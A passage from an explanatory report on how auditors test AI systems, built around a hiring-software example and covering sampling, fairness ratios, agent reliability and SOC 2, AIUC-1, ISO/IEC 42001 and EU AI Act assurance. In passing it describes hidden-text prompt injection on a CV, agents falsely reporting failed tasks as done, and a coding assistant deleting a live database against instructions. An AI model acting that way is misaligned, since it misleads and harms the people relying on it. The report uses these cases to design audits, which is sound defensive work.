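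Annex IV contains nothing like SMACTR's interviews with engineers or its ethical review by outsiders and affected groups. The lack of interviews is a weakness, because auditors learn from them about problems such as a button that marks every application as reviewed.

### How complete is AI documentation?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they publish, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to the enforcement of usage policies. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

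*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, which accounts for part of the drop. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, although the list of companies had also changed.

The most worrying gap for an auditor concerns test scores. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, and a supplier that builds a hiring tool on such a model may be unable to find out whether this happened.

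Documentation is even thinner for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the index found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries (56%). For agents sold to businesses, the share was 66%. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. For many business agents, it was also unclear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. If an agent keeps no log of each run, a trace like the one above can't be completed.

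Both indexes measure disclosure, not accuracy. A blank entry may mean that the company keeps the document private, and an internal auditor or one with contractual access could still get it. Completed entries may also contain errors. Staufer and colleagues gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets, developers document technical details much better than risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described the source data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*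 (2026) found that machine-readable lists of a model's components nearly always had the required fields filled in, but the fields for limitations, safety and datasets were weak or empty. This is probably because software can fill in a field such as architecture automatically, while a person has to think about the limitations.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched more than four million cards, along with discussions and change notes, for mentions of the AI Act. They found about 1,500 relevant records, in which the compliance statements were mostly about who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. This is early evidence, because they stopped collecting new repositories a month after the transparency duties took effect. Still, when a card passes responsibility to the user, that user's auditor has nothing in it to check.

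### Documents that look right and prove little

A completed template can be harder for an auditor to deal with than a blank field, which is at least visibly missing information. If the impact assessments for a hiring tool and a parking app both list "bias" as the main risk and "human oversight" as the safeguard, somebody probably copied one from the other. For this reason, Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Even thoughtful authors leave things out. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

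Records written afterwards are another problem, which SMACTR partly encourages. When documents are missing, Raji and colleagues let auditors write them retroactively or require the product team to do so. This helps the next audit. But an impact assessment written in June can't prove that anyone considered applicants before the launch in January, and an auditor who wrote it can hardly treat it as evidence. The PCAOB's rule for late additions, which requires recording the real date, the author and the reason, would also suit companies. Backdated documents sometimes contain clues that they were backdated, such as an assessment dated January that discusses a feature the supplier added in April.

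Language models have made it easy to produce files that look complete. EU AI Act Compliance Pack Generator's *Article 11*, a vendor's page, advertises software that turns a description of a system into Annex IV documentation, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity in one download. The generated sections carry a review label. The software can arrange what the supplier types in, but it cannot check whether the supplier ran the tests.

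In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, records that the company had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and hadn't properly reviewed the resulting documents. It had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which is a legal requirement. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

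According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the warning letter was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. The letter allows AI-written documents if an authorised person in the company's quality unit reviews and clears them. The agency didn't object to the AI itself, and an attorney made the same point to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*.

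The case shows that a company can have a set of procedures without anyone there knowing what the law requires. An auditor who only checked that the documents existed would have missed this. The inspectors found out by comparing the company's practice with the law and asking about the difference. The letter doesn't quote the AI-written procedures or list errors in them, so it can't show that they were worse than a person's would have been. The company also had many other problems, including insects in the building and no microbiological tests on finished products.

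Two of the FDA's other findings have parallels in the hiring system. Purolea's quality unit had not ensured that staff reviewed batch records before releasing the drugs, much as the recruiter doesn't open most of the rejections. Purolea had also relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that their tests were reliable. The company in the hiring example does the same if it files the supplier's bias report without asking how the supplier ran the test.

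### Does documentation become an end in itself?

Critics complain that this paperwork diverts people from making systems safer. They say engineers spend weeks on a file that only an auditor will read, and the company then treats the file as proof of safety. Laws in California and the EU require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of datasets still hides the practices and reasoning that shaped the system. Raji and colleagues also worried that internal audits could turn into reputation management.

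The evidence above supports part of the complaint. People fill in required fields but neglect the difficult ones, so adding more may only produce more text. But Purolea's problem wasn't too much documentation. Someone who had to write the procedures themselves while consulting the regulations might have noticed the duty to validate the process. The effort of writing helps make a document useful, and a company loses that benefit when it generates the text and nobody reads it.

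Auditors also have to rely on records to establish what happened in the past. Testing the model today can't show, for example, which version ranked applicants last March or whether a person looked at those applicants.

A document is easier to trust if people other than the auditor use it. Recruiters need the queue of applications to do their work, and engineers need the change history to undo a bad update, so they tend to notice errors in either. An error in a 60-page impact assessment that nobody has opened since its approval may go unnoticed. An auditor can ask who last opened the assessment and which decision it changed. If nobody has opened it and it changed no decision, a longer assessment might help less than a two-page document that the head of recruitment has to use when deciding whether to accept the supplier's next update.

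## How do auditors test whether the safeguards work?

The log in the hiring example showed which rejected applications the recruiter opened, but not whether she spots mistakes in them. To test the review itself, the auditor needs to know whether the review procedure would work if the recruiter followed it exactly, and whether she followed it all year.

### Design and operation

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing companies' controls over their financial reporting, treats these as separate tests of "design effectiveness" and "operating effectiveness". A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the important errors when competent people with the necessary authority perform it as prescribed. The recruiter's review fails the design test because she doesn't have time to read every rejection. Suppose the company hires a second recruiter to share the files. The design may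 now be sound, but the review can still fail in operation if rejection letters go out unreviewed while one of them is on leave.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada distinguishes between implementation, meaning the control worked once, and operation, meaning it keeps working over time. A manager who demonstrates a review to the auditor once has shown only that the control was implemented.

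Auditors usually check a safeguard's design before its operation, since there is little point in sampling a control that couldn't work. Tortosa Illana and colleagues tell internal auditors to establish whether a weakness comes from design or operation, because the remedy depends on it. For example, if a recruiter has too many files to read carefully, reminding her to do so won't help.

Companies also replace controls during the year. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor gives an opinion as of a particular date, so they can usually skip testing the old control if the new one has run long enough to test. An auditor of the hiring system would normally test both, because people who applied in March depended on the old one.

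### Four kinds of test

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

| Test | For the recruiter's review | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask her how she reviews rejections | She may describe the procedure and not her habits |
| Observation | Watch her work for an hour | People take more care when somebody is watching |
| Inspection | Read the log and her recorded reasons | A record of a step says little about its quality |
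| Re-performance | Have an experienced recruiter judge the same files without seeing her decisions | It is slow, and the second reader can be wrong too |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a safeguard works, but auditors often learn from it what to inspect. In the hiring example, the auditor asked the administrator and learned about the button that marks every application as reviewed.

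Auditors can also re-perform work done by software. Tortosa Illana and colleagues suggest picking a past run of the model at random, running it again independently and comparing the two sets of rankings. If the two sets differ, somebody may have changed the model or the data, or the system may not give repeatable answers.

But re-performance doesn't always show whether a safeguard works. If the second reader agrees with all 40 rejections that the recruiter approved, the recruiter may be good at catching mistakes, or the software may have made none that day. For a similar reason, the PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts.

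The auditor can separate the two explanations by planting cases with a known answer. With management's consent, the auditor adds 20 invented, clearly qualified applicants to the recruiter's queue of rejections, and the recruiter rescues four, a catch rate of 20%. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, but even 44% would be a poor result for the company's main safeguard.

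### How many cases to check

Auditors often hope to find no errors in a sample, and they can calculate how large it must be for a clean result to mean something. Suppose the auditor can tolerate an error rate of 5%. If the true rate is 5%, one random case has a 95% chance of being clean, and *n* random cases have a chance of 0.95ⁿ of all being clean. The auditor chooses *n* so that this chance is no higher than the detection risk that the audit risk model allows. Solving for *n* gives:

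**n = ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable error rate)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds up. The hiring example allowed a detection risk of 6.25% without reliance on the company's controls and 12.5% with some reliance:

| Tolerable error rate | Detection risk 6.25% | Detection risk 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 cases | 41 cases |
| 1% | 276 cases | 207 cases |

Lowering the tolerable error rate increases the required sample size far more than lowering the accepted detection risk. Even if auditors find no errors in a sample of 41 rejections, the true error rate could still be just under 5%, or almost 1,800 errors among the company's 36,000 yearly rejections.

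GAO (2026) publishes sample sizes in its manual for auditing federal agencies' accounts, and they match the formula. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a 10% risk of wrongly relying on a control, an auditor needs a sample of 45 cases with no errors. One error is acceptable in a sample of 78, and two in a sample of 105.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor has to write down what counts as an error and which cases the sample should represent. "The company sent a rejection before anyone had opened the application" is specific enough that two auditors would count it the same way, whereas "the recruiter didn't review the file properly" is too vague.

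GAO also warns against enlarging a sample after seeing the result, unless the auditor planned to from the start. Suppose an auditor finds one error in 45 cases and tests 33 more, hoping to end up with one in 78. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of accepting the control rises from about 10% to 14%, because the control gets a second chance to pass. Finding out what caused the error is usually more useful.

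The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor spots only four in five, an error rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample has to grow from 41 to 51.

### When the formula fails

**Cases may not be independent.** Software often handles a whole batch with the same settings, so the cases in it are either all right or all wrong. If 5% of daily batches are faulty, an auditor who checks 41 rejections from one day has only a 5% chance of finding the fault. The 41 rejections have to come from 41 different days.

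A random sample can miss errors that are concentrated in one group. If the software makes mistakes in 40% of the 2,000 rejections of disabled applicants and in none of the other rejections, the overall error rate is only 2.2%, and a random sample of 41 rejections has about a 40% chance of containing no errors. To draw a conclusion about disabled applicants, auditors need 41 cases from that group. GAO similarly tells auditors to draw separate samples where offices run their controls differently.

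If the supplier replaced the model in July, a sample of 41 cases spread over the year includes only about 20 from the new model. With the same detection risk, 20 cases without errors rule out only error rates above roughly 10% for the new model. The auditor can't count the old model's cases as evidence about the new one, even if they contain no errors.

### Testing outcomes

Besides testing the company's safeguards, an auditor can look directly at what happened to applicants, most simply by comparing selection rates. If the company shortlists 9% of women and 12% of men, the ratio is 0.75. A common rule of thumb in the United States is to look more closely when the ratio is below four-fifths (0.8).

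How much the ratio proves depends on the number of applicants:

| Women and men who applied | Shortlisted | Plausible range of the true ratio (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 9 and 12 | 0.33 to 1.70 |
| 1,000 each | 90 and 120 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| 10,000 each | 900 and 1,200 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

With 100 applicants of each sex, the data are consistent with a system that strongly favours either men or women. With 1,000, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. Even with 10,000, the data don't quite establish whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. A small company can therefore pass or fail the four-fifths test by chance, so the auditor should report the range of plausible ratios along with the measured ratio.

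A real gap can also have an innocent cause. Suppose one type of post shortlists 6% of applicants and another shortlists 18%, each at the same rate for women and men. If three-quarters of the women but only half of the men apply for the more competitive type, the overall rates are 9% for women and 12% for men. The auditor therefore has to compare people who applied for the same post. Somebody should also ask why so few women apply for the less competitive type.

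Equal rates don't prove that a system is sound either, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs rather than medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses. A measure closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have passed it. In the hiring case, the auditor should ask whether the model predicts good work or only which candidates recruiters preferred in the past.

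Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, found the same substitution in a decade of audits in Latin America, Africa and Asia, along with performance claims that no longer held once the auditors considered how rare the predicted event was. For example, if a tool that detects fake CVs is right 95% of the time for both fake and genuine CVs, and 400 of 40,000 applications are fake, it catches 380 of the fakes but also flags 1,980 genuine applications. About 84% of the applications it flags are therefore genuine.

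Magaard also reports bias that persisted after developers removed protected attributes such as sex or race. The popular test of submitting two CVs that differ only in the name can miss this bias. If the ranking penalises career breaks, both versions will get the same low score. Auditors should also vary career breaks, part-time work and similar features.

### What different access permits

Diakopoulos argues that what an audit can show depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. For the hiring system, more access would allow roughly this:

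| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the system | Whether changing one detail in a CV changes its rank | How real applicants fare |
| The company's applications, rankings and decisions | Selection rates, and mistakes in real cases | What the model learned from |
| Training data and development records | Which groups are scarce in the data, and what the model predicts | Whether the version in use is the one the records describe |
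| Code, settings and model internals | Which version is running, and which inputs drive a ranking | How recruiters use the ranking |

More access doesn't always give auditors better evidence. The internals of a large neural network are hard to interpret, and auditors may learn more about unfair rejections from a year of the company's decisions than from the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also count interviews with staff and governance records as access. They suggest protecting trade secrets by showing them on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

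Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to require documents from providers of general-purpose models and to run its own evaluations. Lena objects that providers still don't have to disclose some decisions that shape the results, such as when to stop testing. Auditors of ordinary systems can also ask about such decisions, because a supplier that runs six bias tests and sends the customer only the best result misleads the customer even if every number is correct.

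### When the supplier refuses

A company's auditor has no such powers, and many suppliers refuse to open their systems. The auditor can still compare selection rates using the applications, rankings and outcomes the company holds. If the contract permits testing, the auditor can also submit the same 200 invented CVs every month. If their order changes, the supplier has probably changed something, whether or not it gave notice.

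Under the PCAOB's advice on outsourced services, the auditor can also obtain a report from the supplier's own auditor, contact the supplier through the customer, ask for tests on site, or test the customer's controls over the service. As one such control, the company could have a recruiter rank 100 random applications each quarter without seeing the software's ranking, and then compare the two. The auditor would check that the recruiter did this and that somebody followed up the differences. This is a decent substitute for seeing the model because it tests the ranking, which is what the company pays for.

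Auditors will still be unable to test some claims, such as the supplier's assurance that its training data were balanced. In an audit of financial controls, an auditor who can't perform the necessary procedures has to withdraw or state that they can't give an opinion. The PCAOB forbids listing the completed tests in such a report, because the list might overshadow the missing opinion.

An internal auditor can rarely withdraw from an audit, but can report separately on what the evidence supports, tell the board which of the supplier's claims nobody has verified, and recommend adding a right to audit when the contract is renewed.

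### Repeated runs

Suppose the company replaces the ranking software with an AI agent that reads CVs, writes to applicants and books interviews. One successful test of the agent proves little, because it may do something different next time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that across four tasks, 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others, even though the runs were set up identically.

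*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, the probability that several runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs in a row all succeed only 59% of the time. This measure suits tasks such as booking interviews, where every failure affects somebody.

Small improvements take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding benchmark in which it took about nine full runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. A supplier that ran its test only once before and once after an update can't credibly advertise a one-point improvement.

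Repeating a case doesn't replace testing more cases. Running ten CVs 20 times each shows how consistently the agent handles those ten, but it isn't a sample of 200 applicants.

The recorded result of a run can also be wrong. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. They reran the benchmark's grading program on the saved output, traced the answers back to actual computation, compared the agent's report with what had happened, and repeated each task five times. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial and fail. Every model sometimes reported completing a task it had failed.

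Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. The other 65 weren't necessarily false, because a pass also failed if the researchers couldn't rerun the grader or if the result was unstable. Auditors should still check an agent's report against other records, for example by looking in the calendar when the agent reports that it booked an interview.

Auditors can also vary the test conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rephrased instructions, reordered data fields and simulated failures of the tools that agents rely on. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They left safety violations out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

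### Attacks, permissions and logs

In an adversarial test, the auditor deliberately tries tricks that an applicant could use, such as hiding an instruction in white text on a CV that tells the agent to rank the CV first. The sampling formula doesn't apply, since attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If 207 attacks fail, the auditor can't conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, because a single trick that works will soon spread among applicants. One successful attack is enough for a finding. The report should say who attacked the system, how, and for how long.

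Because some attacks will succeed, the agent's permissions matter as much as its behaviour. An instruction in the prompt is a weak control. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The auditor should list what the agent's account can do and then attempt a forbidden action in a test copy. If an agent that only needs to read CVs can also delete them, the auditor should report that as a finding, even if the agent has never deleted one.

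The auditor then compares the agent's action log with records that the agent can't edit, such as the mail server's. This can reveal messages that the agent sent but didn't log, or logged but didn't send.

### Approval that has become automatic

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's more important actions. Reviewers can start approving out of habit, especially when the agent is usually right. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US association of audit firms, says a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The Center advises auditors to look at what the reviewer did to identify and investigate anything unusual, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to act on it.

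Suppose the head of recruitment approves 300 of the agent's messages a day, typically within two seconds, and has refused none since spring. The speed is stronger evidence that she isn't checking them than the lack of refusals, since the messages may all have been fine. Planted cases can settle this too. The auditor could add ten messages that invite the wrong person, set up so that they won't be sent even if she approves them, and count how many she stops.

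If she approves all ten, more training is unlikely to help for long. The company would probably do better to ask for her approval only when an action is hard to undo, such as a final rejection. That would leave her with 20 decisions a day that deserve attention.

### When a finding expires

A test result describes the system only on the day of the test. Financial auditors can rely on old results through a method the PCAOB calls benchmarking. If an auditor once tested an automated calculation, confirms that nobody has changed it, and keeps testing the controls over program changes and access, the auditor does not need to repeat the original test every year but still has to renew the baseline from time to time.

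This works well for a payroll formula but badly for a model on a supplier's servers, where the customer often can't confirm that nothing has changed. An unchanged model can also get worse because its inputs change, for instance when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. For the hiring system, the triggers could be:

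| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or cut-off score | Rankings, selection rates and known attacks |
| A new tool or permission for the agent | Forbidden actions and logs |
| Use for a new type of post or in a new country | Outcomes for the new applicants |
| Twice as many applications, or fewer recruiters | Whether anyone still has time for the review |
| A serious complaint or incident | The control that should have prevented it |
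| No known change for a year | A fresh sample of everything important |

The last row covers changes that nobody noticed, and certification schemes such as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, also require periodic retesting.

Retesting everything after each update would take a lot of time, because reading 207 rejections at three minutes each takes more than ten hours and some suppliers update their models every few weeks. A company can instead run a fixed set of test CVs automatically after every update and call in the auditor when the results change by more than an agreed amount. The company should keep part of the set secret and replace some of it each year, because a supplier that knows every test CV can tune its model to pass.

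## What does a third party's report or certificate assure?

A supplier that won't open its system to a customer's auditor will often send a report or certificate from an outside examiner instead. It may answer some of the auditor's questions, but the auditor first has to work out what the examiner looked at. There are three main forms of outside assurance:

| Form | Who examines | What they examine | What a reader can conclude |
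|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An accountant | A claim or a set of controls | The claim was accurate, or the controls met the criteria, on a date or over a period |
| Certification of a management system | A certification body | How an organisation runs its AI | The organisation's processes met the standard when the body checked them |
| Conformity assessment | The provider or, for some products, an outside body | One product | The product met the legal requirements at the time of the assessment |

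The supplier of the job-application system could obtain the first two without any outsider measuring whether its software ranks women fairly.

An accounting firm's report is an attestation only if the firm reaches an independent conclusion against stated criteria. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that firms already sell AI services ranging from impact assessments to model validation. Such work can be useful even when it isn't an attestation.

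### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants express their conclusions at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and give a positive opinion, typically worded as "In our opinion, the controls were effective, in all material respects." For limited assurance, they do less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and state the conclusion as a double negative, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the controls were ineffective.

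How much assurance the second wording gives depends on how much the accountant checked, though it can sound almost as comforting as the first. Suppose nobody opened 5% of the rejected applications. An accountant who checks ten rejected applications at random has a 60% chance of finding no unopened ones, compared with 6% for one who checks 55. Real engagements rarely differ only in sample size, and the standards set no percentage for either level of assurance, so a reader should look at the description of the work as well as the conclusion.

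American accountants call the first kind of engagement an examination and the second a review. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the AICPA proposed in February 2026 to revise its standards for both and had not approved a final version by August. Certification bodies issue or refuse a certificate instead of using these levels, so two certificates can look identical even if one organisation only just passed.

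### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is the AICPA's scheme for reporting on companies that process information for others, as the hiring software's supplier does. Both types of SOC 2 report contain the supplier's description of its system, a statement by its management, and the accountant's opinion.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives a conclusion on whether the supplier described its system fairly and designed suitable controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds a conclusion on whether the controls worked throughout. A customer who wants to know whether the supplier actually restricts access to the CVs needs a Type 2 report.

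Type 2 reports also list the accountant's tests and their results. This is usually the part most worth reading, because the overall opinion can be favourable even if some tests failed. For instance, if two of 25 departing employees kept their access for an extra week, the accountant may decide that other controls made up for it. A customer with thousands of applicants' CVs on the system may consider the same lapse more serious.

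Reports also vary in scope. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* explains that a report addresses one or more of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report on security alone helps a customer judge whether outsiders could steal the CVs, but not whether the software reads them correctly. A report on processing integrity is more relevant to that question, because it addresses whether processing is complete and accurate. However, the accountant judges the controls against the supplier's promises to its customers and its own requirements for the system. If the supplier never promised to treat men and women equally, an unequal ranking may not count as a failure.

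The AICPA wrote its SOC 2 criteria for information systems in general, so that accountants could use them for a payroll service as well as for cloud storage. Many of the criteria fit AI reasonably well. For example, a rule that only authorised staff may change the software matters at least as much for a model that ranks applicants as for payroll. But general criteria don't require anyone to check whether the training data suited the task or whether an applicant can manipulate the model with hidden text.

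In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria that address AI more directly. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the proposal would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. It would also merge overlapping criteria and drop others. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

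But points of focus carry less weight than criteria. They describe what a good control might include, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls don't have to address every one. The accountant and the company decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. A supplier could therefore get a favourable report under the new criteria without having a control for each AI risk on the list. The AICPA also used this method in 2022, when it updated the points of focus without changing the criteria (EY, 2022).

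In November the AICPA also asked for comments on its criteria for describing a system in a SOC 2 report, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Readers rely on this description to know what the opinion covers. If the supplier doesn't mention that its rankings come from another company's language model, the customer won't know to ask who checked that model.

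If approved, the new October criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though suppliers could adopt them early. The report from a twelve-month Type 2 examination that begins in January 2028 would probably reach customers in early 2029. Until then, a buyer can't assume that "SOC 2" on a supplier's website means anyone has examined the supplier's AI.

### AIUC-1 for AI agents

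AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from a private firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a glossary page by the vendor Fini, certification applies to the agent as a product and covers safety, security, reliability, privacy and accountability. This is unusual, since SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 both assess the organization behind the agent.

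AIUC tests the agent by attacking it, and an auditing firm assesses the policies and controls around it. BSI is one firm that offers this "operational controls audit". AIUC approves the auditing firms, whereas national accreditation bodies oversee certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, estimates that the whole assessment takes about four to eight weeks for most organisations and recommends starting with the riskiest agents. AIUC also helps the customer close gaps before the audit, so a certificate may describe an agent that its maker has recently fixed with AIUC's help.

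A certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that it stays valid only if technical testing is done at least every three months. Suppose the hiring supplier sells an agent, and an update released the day after a test makes it easy for applicants to manipulate. The company would process about 10,000 applications before the next test, or 40,000 if tests were yearly. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement for software that changes every few weeks, provided the test can detect the fault.

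Fin mentions hallucinations, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input), unsafe use of tools, harmful outputs and poor handover of cases to a person. A penalty for career breaks might not show up as any of these. An auditor at the hiring company would have to ask for the test report and check whether anyone compared how the agent treats different groups.

The certificate is also narrow. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain one. Its certificate covers an agent that interviews KPMG's staff and collects their expertise, but none of the other AI that the firm uses. A KPMG representative, Aisha Tahirkheli, told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk.

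On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

The two parts complement each other fairly well. An accountant can examine whether the supplier controlled access and changes over a whole year, which a quarterly attack on the agent can't establish. The attack can reveal that the agent obeys hidden instructions, which an accountant would be unlikely to learn from change records. "Comprehensive" still overstates what they cover, because neither part examines how a particular customer uses the agent.

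### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, normally follows a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the certifier reads the organisation's main documents, including its scope, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the certifier interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does what it has written down.

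In stage 2, an auditor at the hiring supplier might pick three of last year's 12 model updates and ask for the impact assessment required for each. If the supplier assessed only nine of the 12, there is a 38% chance that all three sampled updates will have an assessment. The certifier can draw a larger sample, but it also has to cover purchasing, training, complaints and other areas in a few days.

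If the certifier finds a serious failure to meet a requirement, the supplier has to correct it before getting the certificate. For a minor failure, the supplier can usually present a plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter and covers only part of the system. It carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The supplier could replace its ranking model several times between visits. A certified supplier should have a process for handling those changes, but the certifier may never look at the update a customer is worried about.

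Certifiers also have to follow rules, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to those that certify management systems of any kind. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the newer standard as adding requirements for the processes, structure and resources of those that certify AI management systems. Competence is a large part of these requirements. An auditor with 20 years' experience of inspecting factories may be excellent at following records but not know what to ask about a validation dataset. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, the standard addresses the particular challenges of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency in AI.

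A certificate gives more assurance if an accreditation body has checked the certifier. BSI, for instance, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A reader can check the accreditation body's register to confirm that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited only for information security.

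### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a provider of a high-risk system will need a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. Despite the official-sounding name, the assessor is often the provider. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out the routes:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
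| Biometric systems in Annex III, if it doesn't | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including employment | The provider |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Generally the outside body that already assesses the product |

The hiring software falls in the third row. Once the requirements apply in December 2027, its supplier will have to check its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. No outsider needs to examine the software's rankings before the supplier does this. When a notified body takes part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the CE marking, so a buyer can tell whether one was involved.

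According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers know product safety and the risks of a hiring or credit system are different. That concern is reasonable, but the limit leaves the buyer of a hiring tool with the supplier's own conclusion. Because the harmonised standards are missing, a provider of biometric systems can't choose self-assessment, while a provider of hiring software can assess its own product with or without a standard.

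A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which matters for systems that keep learning. An auditor should compare the supplier's latest updates with the list of planned changes. Retraining the ranking model every quarter on similar data may not require a new assessment if the supplier planned it, but switching to a different kind of model probably would.

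### A prototype that looks at both process and results

None of these forms quite answers a buyer's questions about whether the system is good and whether the people behind it are competent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes an assurance process that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed to answer both. They set five requirements: it should cover process and outcomes, include every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

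The assessor first identifies the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected people, and interviews them about each stage from the original business case to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a rubric to grade process and outcome separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team that consulted users carefully might score well on process even if the resulting tool scores badly.

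The whole system finally gets one of four grades:

1. The assessor didn't have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of basic industry expectations.
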